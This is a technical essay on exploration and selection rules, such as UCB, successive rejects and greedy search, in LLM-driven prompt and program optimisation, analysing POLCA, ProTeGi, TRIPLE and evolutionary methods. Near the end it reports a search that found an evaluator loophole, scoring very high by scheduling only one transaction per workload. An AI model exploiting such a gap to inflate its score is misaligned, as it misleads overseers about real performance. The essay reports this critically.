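In *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026), Q is the best score among a candidate's direct children, or its own score if it has none. t is the total number of selections the search has made, and v is the number of times it has selected this candidate. P is larger for higher-ranked candidates, s is the range of scores so far, and c is an adjustable constant. The rule follows Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), who also trained the LLM during the search in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*. They use the maximum over children instead of the average because they want one excellent solution and do not care how good the others are.

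In the example, the search has made 14 selections and holds 15 candidates. If c is 1 and P rises in equal steps from 1/120 for the worst candidate to 15/120 for the best, the outline has a score of 0.80 plus a bonus of 0.002, and the leader has 0.78 plus 0.013, so the outline ranks higher. Both rank behind the leader's best rewrite, which scored 0.78 and has a bonus of 0.14 because the search has never selected it.

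The rule varies between systems, and the differences can change this ranking. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) describes a version in which Q is the best score among a candidate and all its descendants. This ties the outline and the leader at 0.80, so the bonus determines which ranks higher. The starting candidate always has the highest Q under this definition, because every discovery descends from it. In *Semantic Exploration with Adaptive Gating for Efficient Problem Solving with Language Models* (2025), P can be the probability the LLM assigns to an action instead of a rank.

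Taking the maximum over children is risky when scores are noisy. Suppose all of a parent's children have a true pass rate of 50%, and each runs once on ten tasks. With four children, there is a 20% chance that the best one passes eight or more. Yuksekgonul and colleagues generate 64 children each time they select a parent, which raises the chance to 97%. A parent's Q therefore rises just because it has more children, and unlike an inflated UCB score, it never falls again. This matters less in Yuksekgonul and colleagues' mathematics problems, where a computer can score solutions exactly. In a noisy prompt search, Q would need to be based on repeated evaluations of the best child, or on an average over descendants as in AB-MCTS.

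### Logarithmic bounds borrowed from a fixed list

Some papers justify an LLM-driven search by quoting the logarithmic regret bound for a fixed list of arms. An example is *Optimizing Prompt Sequences using Monte Carlo Tree Search for LLM-Based Optimization*, by Yu, Bastian and colleagues (2025). Their system turns a written description of an optimisation problem into a program. It splits the description into components, and an LLM proposes an instruction for handling each one. The instructions form a tree in which a complete path gives a plan. The system writes and runs a program for the plan, has an LLM grade the result from −1 to 10, and passes the grade back up the path. At each node, it chooses the child with the highest value of

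average grade + c √(log(visits to the parent) / visits to the child).

From this they derive a regret bound for n simulations:

regret ≤ sum over worse children of Δ × (2R² log n / Δ² + constant),

where R = 11 is the range of the grades and Δ is a child's gap to the best child.

The sum covers only children the LLM has already written, and the best child is the best of those. Suppose the LLM has written two instructions with average grades of 3 and 2, and a third instruction, which it has not written, would average 9. A search that settles on the first instruction has almost no regret by this definition, but it loses an average of six points per simulation compared with the missing instruction. The bound does not depend on how likely the LLM is to write a good instruction.

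As printed, the algorithm makes this problem worse. It proposes a new instruction only at a node that has no children, so after the first simulation every node on the path has exactly one child. There is then only one option to select at each step, so the regret is zero regardless of the plan's quality. The accompanying text describes a tree that branches, so the actual system may differ.

If new children keep arriving, the number of terms in the sum grows, and the bound is no longer logarithmic unless that number is limited. One of the system's rules could limit it, because the search reuses an existing sibling when a new instruction gets the same grade from an LLM evaluator. If these grades are whole numbers from 0 to 10, no node can have more than eleven children. This limit has the same role as N_ε in the theorem for *POLCA*, but the rule can discard a much better instruction because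 it happened to get the same grade as a poor one.

The derivation also assumes that each child's grades are independent and have a fixed average. In a tree, the average grade below a child changes as the search learns which descendants to prefer. A child can look poor at first because the search has tried only bad continuations, and the tail bound does not cover this kind of error. The derivation also omits the bonus when it bounds the probability of selecting a worse child, so it does not show how large c has to be. For grades with a range of 11, the equivalent of UCB1's bonus has c = 11√2, or about 15.6, so the familiar √2 would be far too small.

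## Choosing the candidate to return

The convergence theorem limits how often the search selects candidates that are not near-optimal, but it does not cover which candidate the search returns at the end. POLCA returns the one with the highest average score, even if that average comes from only a few evaluations. In Ren and colleagues' shop runs, a new prompt enters the store with two scores. Suppose the last round adds five prompts with a true pass rate of 50%. If their results are independent, there is a 76% chance that at least one passes both of its tasks and outranks a prompt that has passed 70 tasks out of 100. Earlier in the search, such a prompt does little harm because the next round re-tests the prompts with the highest averages.

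### From selection counts to a returned candidate

One way of choosing has a guarantee that follows directly from the theorem. Pick one of the n selections at random and return the candidate that the search selected at that point. Let W be the number of selections that went to candidates worth at most B − γ. With probability W/n, the draw returns one of these, which falls short of the ceiling by at most B. Otherwise the shortfall is less than γ. So

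expected shortfall ≤ γ + B × (bound on selections / n).

In the worked example with ten million selections, the printed bound is 13% of n and limits the expected shortfall to 0.23. The tightened bound is about 3.6% of n and limits the expected shortfall to 0.14. Bubeck and colleagues use the same method for a fixed list, where the expected shortfall from the best arm is exactly the regret divided by n.

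A real search can improve on this bound by using its own scores. Each fresh score equals its candidate's true value on average, however the search selected that candidate. The average score over all n selections therefore estimates the expected true value of a candidate drawn at random from those selections. With probability 95%, this estimate is too high by at most σ√(2 log 20 / n), which is about 0.04 for 1,000 selections with σ = 0.5. If 52% of those selections passed, a random draw has an expected pass rate of at least 48% at that confidence level, and a more careful choice should do better.

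The table compares three such choices in a search that ranked candidates by average score, with n = 1,000. The lower confidence bound is the average minus the bonus.

| Candidate | Passes | Average | Lower confidence bound | Rule that returns it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 1 of 1 | 1.00 | −1.63 | Highest average |
| Recent prompt | 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.07 | None |
| Older prompt | 70 of 100 | 0.70 | 0.44 | Highest lower bound |
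| Early leader | 120 of 200 | 0.60 | 0.41 | Most evaluations |

Returning the most-selected candidate works well after a long search that ranks by UCB score. In the worked example with narrow bands, a candidate worth 0.9 or less is selected at most about 5,600 times, plus a few more while the search waits for a better one. If the search makes 300,000 selections among at most fifty candidates, the most-selected one has at least 6,000. With probability above 99.9%, that candidate is therefore near-optimal, with a shortfall below γ, whereas a random draw could still return a bad one.

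Returning the candidate with the highest lower confidence bound gives a guarantee at any budget. If every average is within one bonus of its true value, the returned candidate's true value is at least its lower bound, which is at least as high as any other candidate's lower bound. Its true value can therefore be lower than another candidate's by at most twice that other candidate's bonus. However, this rule rarely returns a candidate found late in the search. A prompt with an average of 0.90 needs 33 evaluations before its lower bound passes that of the older prompt in the table. A search that uses this rule should stop proposing candidates before the end and use the remaining evaluations on its best recent ones.

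When the search ranks by UCB score, the three rules mostly order candidates the same way, except for new ones. The search keeps the UCB scores roughly equal, so a candidate with more evaluations, and therefore a smaller bonus, must have a higher average and a higher lower bound.

### Low regret slows identification

Bubeck and colleagues' theorem on the conflict between low regret and a good final pick applies to pass/fail scores. Suppose a rule keeps its regret below a constant times some function ε(n) on every problem. Then for any three or more arms with different pass rates below 1, some ordering of the arms gives

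expected shortfall of the final pick ≥ (Δ/2) × exp(−D × ε(n)),

where Δ is the smallest gap and D is a constant that depends on the pass rates. The proof considers the case where the best and the worst arm both fail on every pull, so that their scores look the same. The fewer pulls they get, the likelier this is. For UCB1, ε(n) is log n, so the shortfall can shrink no faster than a power of n.

This matters less for prompt search than it seems. Suppose two candidates have true values of 0.6 and 0.5. With Ren and colleagues' bonus, a long search of n selections gives the worse one about 100 log n evaluations, the point at which its bonus equals the 0.1 gap. The chance that its average is still as high as 0.6 is then at most about 1/n², or one in ten billion after 100,000 selections. An even split would make the error rarer still, but the difference would have no practical effect. At small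 budgets, the wide bonus already spreads evaluations almost evenly, and the practical question is whether another rule can concentrate them sooner on the few candidates that might be best.

### Rules built for identification

How difficult it is to identify the best of K candidates depends mainly on

H = sum over worse candidates of 1/gap².

For the fifty prompts with one at 70% and the rest at 50%, H is 49/0.04, or 1,225. The table lists four rules and, ignoring constant factors, the number of evaluations each needs to limit the chance of a wrong pick to δ.

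| Rule | How it works | Evaluations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Successive rejects | Tests all remaining candidates equally and drops the worst after each phase | H log K × log(K/δ) |
| UCB-E | Selects by average + √(a/T), where a depends on H and the budget n | H × log(nK/δ) |
| Sequential halving | Divides the budget into about log₂ K equal rounds and drops the worse half after each | H log K × log(log K/δ) |
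| LUCB | Tests the leader and the rival with the highest UCB score, and stops when the leader's lower bound passes that score | H × log(H/δ) |

Audibert, Bubeck and Munos introduced successive rejects and UCB-E in 2010. LUCB followed in 2012 and sequential halving in 2013. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe successive rejects as optimal up to a logarithmic factor. It runs in phases that grow longer as candidates drop out. If the fifty prompts share 1,000 evaluations, successive rejects gives every prompt at least 5 evaluations and the last two 119 each. Sequential halving gives each prompt 3 evaluations in the first round, and the two finalists end up with 168 each. Ranking by UCB score would give the best prompt only about 44 evaluations.

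In UCB-E, the right bonus for identifying the best candidate depends on the budget. Its analysis gives the best guarantee when a, the parameter that sets the bonus's width, is close to 0.69 × (n − K)/H, which is 0.54 here. Ren and colleagues' bonus corresponds to a = log n, or 6.9, so UCB-E's bonus is about a quarter as wide. UCB-E's a grows linearly with n, so its bonus becomes the wider one beyond about 17,000 evaluations. Setting a this way is difficult in practice because H depends on the candidates' true values, which are unknown.

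The evaluation budgets derived from proven guarantees are far too large to use for planning. The theorem for successive rejects requires about 50,000 evaluations to guarantee a 95% chance of finding the best of the fifty prompts, but splitting 5,000 evaluations evenly among the prompts achieves about 95%.

Finding the single best candidate can also be an unnecessarily strict goal. *Revisiting Simple Regret* (2022) notes that the chance of missing the best arm always bounds the shortfall of the returned one. But if the search adds a second good prompt, worth 69%, H jumps from 1,225 to more than 11,000, even though that prompt is only one percentage point worse than the best. LLM optimisers often produce such near-ties. LUCB can be given a tolerance so that it stops once no rival can be more than, say, two points better.

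All four rules need a fixed list of candidates. An LLM-driven search can apply them after the LLM has stopped proposing candidates, or in every round to choose among that round's proposals.

### Tests on prompts

Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023) introduced ProTeGi in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*. In this method, an LLM sees some of a prompt's errors, describes what is wrong with the prompt, and rewrites it accordingly. In each round, the search keeps four prompts, draws eight successors from each, and uses a bandit rule to choose the next four. Pryzant and colleagues expected successive rejects to beat UCB because successive rejects is designed to identify the best candidate and has no bonus to tune. The table gives their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for detecting attempts to break an LLM's rules (jailbreaks) and for detecting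 false political statements.

| Rule | Jailbreaks, 25 evaluations per prompt | Jailbreaks, 50 | False statements, 25 | False statements, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| UCB | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| UCB-E | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Successive rejects | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Sequential halving | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

UCB matched or beat successive rejects in all four columns, but the evidence is thin because each figure averages three runs with 150 test examples. Each figure is also the best test score among the four prompts left at the end, so the experiment did not require the search to choose one.

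UCB's lead over the even split is also odd. The bonus was c√(log t / T) with c = 2, twice as wide as Ren and colleagues' for σ = 0.5. With a bonus this wide, a prompt 20 points better than the rest gets only about one and a half times as many evaluations as each of the others. The printed algorithm may explain UCB's lead. It adds each new score, divided by the count, to the old estimate without first reducing that estimate, so the estimate keeps growing and is not an average. If the code does the same, it favours prompts it has already tested often, and the results are not a test of standard UCB.

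A year later, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification*, tested how to choose a prompt separately from how to write one. Their framework, TRIPLE, applies best-arm identification rules to a fixed pool of prompts. In the main test, an LLM wrote 30 prompts per task, and each rule had 150 evaluations to find the best. With that budget, sequential halving drops half the pool after scoring each prompt once. The other basic rule, continuously reject, can drop a prompt after any evaluation instead of waiting for the end of a phase.

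Over twelve tasks and 20 runs with GPT-3.5, sequential halving chose prompts that were on average 15% more accurate than those from an even split of the evaluations and 5% more accurate than those from UCB. Continuously reject had gains of 12% and 3%. With Llama 2, both methods gained 15–16% over the even split and 6–7% over UCB. These are relative gains, and the advantage depended on the small budget. At ten evaluations per prompt, continuously reject still led the even split by 9.7%, but at thirty all the methods did about equally well.

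That last result casts further doubt on the ranking from 2023, because Pryzant and colleagues used 25 and 50 evaluations per prompt, and Shi and colleagues would expect little difference at those budgets. Shi and colleagues also tested their rules within the ProTeGi search, with ten prompts and 50 evaluations in each of three rounds. Continuously reject beat UCB on nine of the twelve tasks, tied on one and lost on two. Mean accuracy over the tasks rose from 64% to 69%.

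A version that predicted accuracy from prompt embeddings reached 73%. In Ren and colleagues' shop experiment, similar predictions were no better than average scores. The difference may come from the pools, since averages over five evaluations per prompt are so noisy that even a rough prediction helps. Shi and colleagues also tested pools of 150 prompts with only 100 evaluations, where the search can't try every prompt and has to rely on the embeddings.

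More recent work has moved from fixed budgets to a fixed level of confidence. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Simulation Experiment for Large Language Model Policy Optimization*, choose among combinations of system prompts, safety rules and sampling settings. A judge compares two responses and picks the better one, so no candidate has a numerical score. They prove that the most efficient way to rule out a candidate is to compare it only with the rival that beats it most clearly. As δ becomes small, the total number of comparisons is at least about

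log(1/δ) × sum over worse candidates of 1/d,

where d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between that rival's win rate and an even 50%. With five worse candidates and δ = 5%, this comes to about 740 comparisons if the clearest win rate is 60% for each, but only 78 if it is 80%.

Even an efficient rule can need thousands of comparisons to be confident about a few dozen similar candidates. In a simulation with 32 candidates described by six features, their method stopped after about 6,500 comparisons on average, while rival methods took 15,000 to 23,000. All of these counts depend on a stopping threshold that the theory does not justify, though their method was right far more often than the required 95%. On real tasks with six candidates and at most 90 comparisons, it matched or beat the other methods.

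### Sizing the final test

A final test runs the leading candidates on fresh tasks and returns the one with the highest new average. Suppose two prompts have true pass rates of 60% and 65%, like the parent and child in the earlier example. The variance of the difference between two scores is then 0.47 on separate tasks and about 0.15 on shared ones. To choose the better prompt with a given probability, each prompt needs

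(z² × variance) / 0.05² evaluations,

where z is 1.28 for 90%, 1.64 for 95% and 2.33 for 99%.

| Goal | Evaluations per prompt, separate tasks | Shared tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the better prompt 90% of the time | 307 | 97 |
| Choose it 95% of the time | 506 | 160 |
| Choose it 99% of the time | 1,012 | 319 |
| Detect the gain 80% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate | 1,156 | 365 |

The last row applies when someone needs evidence that the new prompt is better, for instance before replacing one that already works. Choosing between two new prompts takes less than half as many evaluations, because picking the worse one loses only five points. If each prompt gets a hundred evaluations on separate tasks, the better one has the higher average about 77% of the time.

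To decide how much of the budget to reserve, suppose the search ends with k finalists whose true values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. A test with M evaluations in total improves on picking a finalist at random by about

s × e × √(M / (M + kσ²/s²)),

where e is the expected maximum of k standard normal draws, or 1.16 for five finalists. With s = 0.05 and σ = 0.5, the gains are:

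| Evaluations in the final test | Expected gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 2.4 |
| 200 | 3.1 |
| 500 | 4.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.7 |

The test should grow until another hundred evaluations would add more if spent on the search. With a budget of 1,000 evaluations, the test should get about 100 if the search still gains one point per hundred towards the end, and about 500 if it gains only 0.2 points per hundred. Many searches make most of their progress early, which favours a larger test. The number of finalists matters less. With a test of 100 evaluations, any number from five to ten gives nearly the same expected gain if the finalists are equally promising at the start.

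The test must use fresh scores because of the winner's curse, which also inflates the top score in the test itself. Among five equally good finalists with 100 evaluations each, the top score is almost six points too high on average. Publishing the winner's pass rate therefore requires another batch of evaluations, but only of that candidate.

### When the search score measures the wrong thing

As with a biased judge, more evaluations do not help if the search score is a poor substitute for the result that matters. In *Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search*, Shrestha, Timofte and Ignatov (2026) searched for programs that alter training images, for example by cropping or recolouring them, so that an image classifier learns better. They scored each program after one epoch (one pass through the training images), then retrained the classifier for 20 epochs with up to ten of the top-scoring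 programs from each search method. The table shows the best accuracy at each stage on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

| Source of programs | Programs scored | Best after 1 epoch | Best after 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute-force search | 6,000 | 61.2% | 81.2% |
| OlympicCoder | 10 | 47.1% | 87.3% |
| OlympicCoder, fine-tuned | 270 | 59.0% | 86.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 10 | 51.4% | 81.4% |
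| Qwen2.5-Coder, fine-tuned | 270 | 59.7% | 88.8% |

Of these five methods, brute-force search had retrained programs with the highest average one-epoch score and the lowest average accuracy after 20 epochs. Across all 43 retrained programs, the correlation between the two scores was −0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.32 to 0.28).

Shrestha and colleagues attribute the reversal to picking the maximum of thousands of noisy scores. Noise can't be the whole explanation, because one-epoch scores of the same programs on two different networks had a correlation of 0.85. The one-epoch score is fairly repeatable, but it measures how quickly a network starts to learn, and strong image alterations slow early learning but can help later. Unaltered images gave 58.3% after one epoch and 76.6% after twenty, while TrivialAugment, a standard method that alters each image at random, gave 46.7% and 80.4%. Averaging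 more one-epoch runs would reduce the noise but would not remove the preference for mild alterations.

The comparison does not show that LLMs write better programs than brute-force search finds. Shrestha and colleagues retrained all ten programs from each of the two models without fine-tuning, but only ten of the 6,000 brute-force programs, selected by their one-epoch scores. Retraining a random sample of the 6,000 would separate the effect of the programs' source from the effect of selection by score, but they did not do this. Each accuracy also comes from a single training run.

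On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the correlation was 0.76 and the two rankings of the methods nearly agreed. Which case applies can't be determined from the one-epoch scores alone, so a search has to test some candidates both ways. It should include a few drawn at random, because the top scorers may all share a flaw. On CIFAR-10, a hundred full retrainings would take about 24 GPU-hours, a third of what brute-force search used for its one-epoch scores.

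## What experiments show

Ren and colleagues ran POLCA on four benchmarks. In the runs they report, the search always selected the stored candidates with the highest average scores. The UCB score appears only in their theorem and, as an option, in an appendix. In their ICML summary, they describe re-evaluating the most promising candidates and don't mention a UCB run. The experiments therefore test repeated evaluation combined with the novelty filter and a shared summary of past attempts, but not the UCB bonus.

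### Four benchmarks

| Benchmark | What the search writes | Tasks | LLM | Runs | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | Extra instructions for the shop agent | 10 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6 | Choice of tasks, agent, simulated customer |
| HotpotQA | A prompt for questions that need facts from several passages | 100 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3 | Choice of tasks, answering model |
| VeriBench, full score | A Lean 4 translation of a Python program | 41, with a separate search for each | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 | LLM judge |
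| VeriBench, compilation only | The same | 140, with a separate search for each | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 | None |
| KernelBench | A GPU program for matrix multiplication | 16, with a separate search for each | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 | Almost none |

POLCA ran for 100 rounds on the first two benchmarks. On VeriBench, each search could use up to 50 evaluations per task. The experiments used LLMs from 2024 and 2025. Current ones are much stronger, so the comparison might give different results today.

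The competing methods were GEPA, OpenEvolve and, on some benchmarks, DSPy. OpenEvolve is an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's evolutionary program search. Ren and colleagues used DSPy, a framework for building LLM programs, to run a simple loop that always revises its latest candidate.

On τ-bench, OpenEvolve ran each new prompt once on all ten training tasks and kept that score. GEPA also used the ten tasks as its validation set. POLCA ran each prompt on two tasks at a time and added more scores whenever it selected a prompt again. Averaged over six runs, POLCA found clearly better prompts than the other two. The next table gives the pass rates of each method's best prompt, including on tasks not used in the search.

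| Prompt | Ten training tasks | Other 105 tasks | All 115 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base prompt | 34.8% | 39.2% | 38.9% |
| OpenEvolve | 37.3% | 42.2% | 41.8% |
| GEPA | 55.7% | 41.7% | 42.9% |
| POLCA | 57.5% | 42.5% | 43.9% |

The table has no error estimates. If each prompt ran ten times per task, as in the other tests of finished prompts, the difference between two prompts would have a standard error of up to 7 points on the ten training tasks and up to 2 points on the other 105. POLCA's 1.8-point lead over GEPA on the training tasks is well within that error, and so are the differences between the three methods on the other tasks.

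POLCA raised the pass rate by 22.7 points on the ten training tasks and by 3.3 points on the rest. GEPA raised it by 20.9 and 2.5 points. Most of what both methods learned was specific to the training tasks. A better selection rule would not fix this, because a candidate's true value in the theorem is an average over the tasks used in the search.

OpenEvolve's small gain on the training tasks is consistent with Ren and colleagues' explanation that it relies on scores from a single test, which favours prompts that scored well by chance.

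POLCA also did best on HotpotQA. The search and the final test used the same 100 questions, so this result doesn't measure performance on new ones. OpenEvolve first tested each prompt on 20 questions and ran it on all 100 only if at least half the answers were right. A prompt with a true accuracy of 60% fails this first stage 13% of the time and is never retested.

POLCA again led all three competitors on VeriBench's full score, which includes the LLM judge's rating. The compilation test doesn't use the judge and scores a translation 1 if it compiles and 0 otherwise.

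| Method | Share of the 140 programs that compiled |
|---|---|
| POLCA | 95.2% ± 0.5 |
| DSPy | 88.8% ± 2.3 |
| OpenEvolve | 73.8% ± 1.0 |
| GEPA | 69.5% ± 1.0 |

POLCA's clearest win is on translation, where evaluations have no noise for it to handle better. Ren and colleagues credit the win to POLCA working from several starting points in parallel and summarizing failures from all of them. These two features may also account for part of its lead on the noisy benchmarks. Ranking by the average can't explain the translation result, because every stored translation has an average of 0 until one compiles, and then the task is solved.

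DSPy came second although it builds on its latest proposal, which the second theorem shows can take exponentially longer than building on the best so far. The theorem implies no disadvantage for DSPy here, because with only two possible scores, a single success finishes the task and both strategies have the same bound of 1/δ0 proposals.

On KernelBench, a program counted as a success if it was correct and ran faster than the standard PyTorch version. POLCA had the most successes for a given number of steps. But this result comes from a single run on 16 tasks, so one task changes the success rate by more than six percentage points.

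### Steps and evaluations

The main comparisons measure progress per evaluation step. Evaluations run in parallel, up to ten on τ-bench and five on VeriBench, count as one step. This approximates waiting time and favours methods that test several candidates at once.

POLCA's advantage is smaller when methods are compared by the number of individual evaluations. On VeriBench, POLCA started slightly behind DSPy, and on KernelBench it did not consistently beat GEPA, which works sequentially there. Ren and colleagues explain that with ten evaluations, DSPy can make ten successive revisions, each informed by the one before. POLCA uses the same ten to test five candidates in parallel, twice, so no candidate has been revised more than twice. POLCA usually catches up later in the search.

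A company with plenty of computing capacity may care mostly about waiting time, while someone paying for each agent conversation will care about the number of evaluations. The convergence theorem counts selections one at a time, so it does not cover the benefit of running them in parallel.

### Predicting scores from embeddings

A search could save evaluations if it could predict a prompt's pass rate from its text. In Ren and colleagues' failed attempt to do this on τ-bench, each of the five regression models learned from a different random subset of the pass/fail results. The models were logistic regressions on a prompt's embedding z:

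predicted pass rate = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·z + b))),

where the weights w and the constant b come from the training data.

Across three runs and several training set sizes, the prompt with the best average score consistently did better in new tests than the prompts chosen by the highest, mean or lowest of the five predictions.

Picking by the highest of five predictions resembles a UCB rule, because a prompt gets a higher score when the models' predictions differ, while picking by the lowest resembles a lower confidence bound. Neither helped, probably because the predictions were poor. Ren and colleagues suggest that a model can't predict a prompt's score well without information about the tasks. There may also be too little data, since the embedding has 768 dimensions and a run produces at most about 500 prompts. The test covered only the choice among finished candidates, so it does not show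 whether predictions could help guide the search.

### Why the average can be enough

A search that ranks candidates by their average score can abandon a good one after a few unlucky scores. Several features of POLCA make this less harmful than in the two-candidate example.

POLCA selects five candidates at a time. A prompt with a true pass rate of 70% passes at least one of its first two tasks 91% of the time. POLCA selects it again if fewer than five stored prompts have a higher average, whereas a search that selects one candidate at a time would do so only if the prompt ranked first.

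The small first batches also cause some exploration by accident. Any new prompt that passes both of its first tasks goes to the top of the list, so the search tests it again in the next round.

New candidates also keep arriving, so the search has an alternative to re-testing the ones that did badly. Suppose one new prompt in 50 has a pass rate of 70% and the others have 40%. Of the prompts that fail both of their first tasks, the share that are good is

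(0.02 × 0.09) / (0.02 × 0.09 + 0.98 × 0.36) = 0.5%, or about one in 200.

A fresh proposal is four times as likely to be good as one of these rejects, so returning to the rejects makes sense only if proposals take much more compute than evaluations. On τ-bench, POLCA's search used about 31 million tokens per run, or roughly 62,000 per proposal, not counting the agent's conversations. If the LLM optimiser rarely finds an improvement, losing one does more harm, but fewer of the rejects are then good prompts.

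The theorem's UCB bonus is also far too large for a τ-bench run, which is much too short for the theorem's bound to be informative. With σ = 0.5 and n = 1,000, a new prompt that has failed both of its tasks has a UCB score of 1.86, higher than the 1.83 of a prompt that has passed all ten of its tasks. The search would therefore spend nearly all its selections on new prompts.

A smaller bonus might be a useful compromise. With the bonus cut to a tenth, a prompt with one pass in two tasks scores 0.69 and one with 12 passes in 20 scores 0.66, so the search tests the newer prompt first. A prompt that has failed both of its tasks scores 0.19, so the search tests it after the other two.

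If a good prompt scores low by chance, new proposals can't correct the error, because the novelty filter discards reworded versions of the same idea. Ranking by the average also keeps the search away from the stored version. A UCB rule would eventually re-test it. A search that ranks by the average could instead re-evaluate a stored prompt when the LLM optimiser proposes a near-duplicate.

### Greedy search against other rules

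The most systematic test of greedy search with an LLM comes from Li (2026), in *Greedy Is a Strong Default*. Claude Opus 4.6 read the results of one candidate and proposed a better one. The greedy rule accepted a proposal only if it improved the validation score. The main alternative was simulated annealing, which also accepts a worse candidate with probability

exp(−loss / temperature)

and lowers the temperature from round to round. This lets a search leave a candidate that no small change can improve.

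Li compared the two rules on two tasks. In one, the LLM wrote rules for classifying breast tumours. In the other, it tuned 12 settings of XGBoost, a machine-learning method, to predict incomes from census data. Li also ran the second task with three LLM agents working in parallel, each told to explore a different region. The census results are AUC scores, which give the probability that the model ranks a random high earner above a random low earner.

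| Task | Rule | Mean test result over three runs | Average effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours | Greedy | 95.9% | 3.3 rounds |
| Tumours | Simulated annealing | 94.1% | 6.7 rounds |
| Census | Greedy | 0.9314 | 13 evaluations |
| Census | Simulated annealing | 0.9313 | 28 evaluations |
| Census | Three parallel agents | 0.9313 | 33 evaluations |

The extra exploration brought no measurable gain and used two to three times as many evaluations on the census task. Li attributes the lack of gain to the LLM already knowing which settings usually work, which keeps its proposals in a small region with a single peak. The first round brought most of the improvement on all four tasks in the study, including two that used only the greedy rule.

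The differences in quality are too small to show that greedy search is better. The tumour test set has 114 samples, so the gap of 1.8 points is two samples. The annealing schedule was also lenient towards worse candidates for such short searches. A candidate that got one more validation sample wrong had an 85% chance of being accepted in the first round and, by my calculation from the published schedule, still about a 50% chance in the fifth.

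One of the greedy runs also casts doubt on the idea that there is a single peak. On a third task, tuning an image classifier, two of three runs reached the same 16 settings and a test accuracy of 85.8%. The other run kept a different training algorithm and stopped at 84.1%, slightly below the starting configuration's 84.5%. Li did not try simulated annealing on this task. On the census task, CMA-ES, a standard numerical optimiser, tied with the best greedy run for the highest score, 0.9317. It reached that score in 50 evaluations with an unconventional combination of settings that none of the LLM searches found.

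These experiments provide little evidence about noisy evaluations, because the search compared candidates on fixed validation data and simulated annealing accepts worse candidates instead of re-testing uncertain ones. They show that the choice of search rule can be unimportant with a strong LLM optimiser when a few good proposals are enough.

In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) studied longer searches and found that the best method depends on the budget. They ran OpenEvolve and two newer evolutionary methods, EvoX and AdaEvolve, on five tasks with GPT-5 mini. For each task, they ran each method 40 independent times, with 200 iterations per run. They then used the logs to calculate the expected best score for any number of runs and iterations. The table shows the results for Cloudcast, where programs plan cheap ways to copy data between cloud regions. Scores are multiplied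 by 1,000, and higher is better.

| Method | One run | Best of 40 runs |
|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 | 1.59 |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 | 1.52 |
| EvoX | 1.19 | 1.82 |

EvoX is the worst choice for a single run because its typical run is poor, but some of its runs are excellent, which makes it the best choice when the search can be run forty times. Restarting a search is a way to explore without a UCB score, and it can reach candidates that a single run would miss.

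The best way to divide a budget into runs also varied. With a tenth of the full budget on PRISM, a task of scheduling LLM requests, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 iterations and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22. The choice made little difference, since OpenEvolve's expected score rose only from 26.240 with one full run to 26.256 with forty. On transaction scheduling, AdaEvolve reached its best score within 40 iterations, and the other 160 did not improve it.

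That last result has another explanation. AdaEvolve's best program scored 21,277, more than four times any earlier result, by scheduling only one of the 100 transactions in each workload. The evaluator did not check that the schedule was complete. Two of the 40 runs found this trick. If both scored about the same, the other 38 averaged roughly 3,900, and AdaEvolve ranked first among single runs, with an average of 4,766 against 4,255 for EvoX, only because of those two. Wider search is more likely to find such loopholes, and re-testing does not expose them because the program gets the same high score every time.

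POLCA's rankings warrant caution because they are based on few runs. Ren and colleagues compared averages over one to six runs, with only one on KernelBench. Oved and colleagues found that rankings based on few runs often differ from those at the full budget. OpenEvolve might also have done better if its evaluations had been divided among several shorter runs.

### Whether LLMs explore by themselves

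The software may not need an exploration rule if the LLM balances new and proven options itself. In three 2026 studies that tested this, the LLM chose what to evaluate next.

Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, asked three LLMs to find the lowest point of unknown functions within 50 evaluations. Each LLM saw only the permitted range and its earlier guesses with their results. They compared this plain LLM with CMA-ES and with a tree search that used UCB1 to choose which earlier guess the LLM should build on. The table averages results across the three LLMs. Its first two result columns give the plain LLM's wins, then the other method's, and coverage is the share of the search space that a method explored.

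| Problems | LLM against CMA-ES | LLM against UCB1 tree | LLM coverage | CMA-ES coverage | UCB1 tree coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random formulas | 82–18 | 87–13 | 35% | 45% | 96% |
| 100 physical systems | 40–60 | 54–46 | 22% | 71% | 96% |
| 48 standard test functions, two variables | 26–22 | 29–19 | 26% | 37% | 83% |
| 48 standard test functions, five variables | 13–35 | 25–23 | 20% | 41% | 79% |

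The LLMs searched greedily: when given ten random points and asked for more, they always made their next guess close to the best point so far. Telling them to act as Bayesian optimisers, which weigh uncertainty explicitly, did not change this. Greedy search worked well on the random formulas, which have many good low points, but did worse than CMA-ES on the physical systems, where the best point is isolated.

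Of these tests, the one with the UCB1 tree comes closest to combining a UCB rule with an LLM optimiser, and the tree did worse on average than the plain LLM in all four sets. It explored nearly everything and had few evaluations left to refine its best candidates. Redko and colleagues attribute this partly to their settings. The functions had no noise, so the experiment tests how the bonus spreads the search, not whether it protects against unlucky scores. The result still agrees with the calculation for POLCA that a standard bonus is too wide for a short search.

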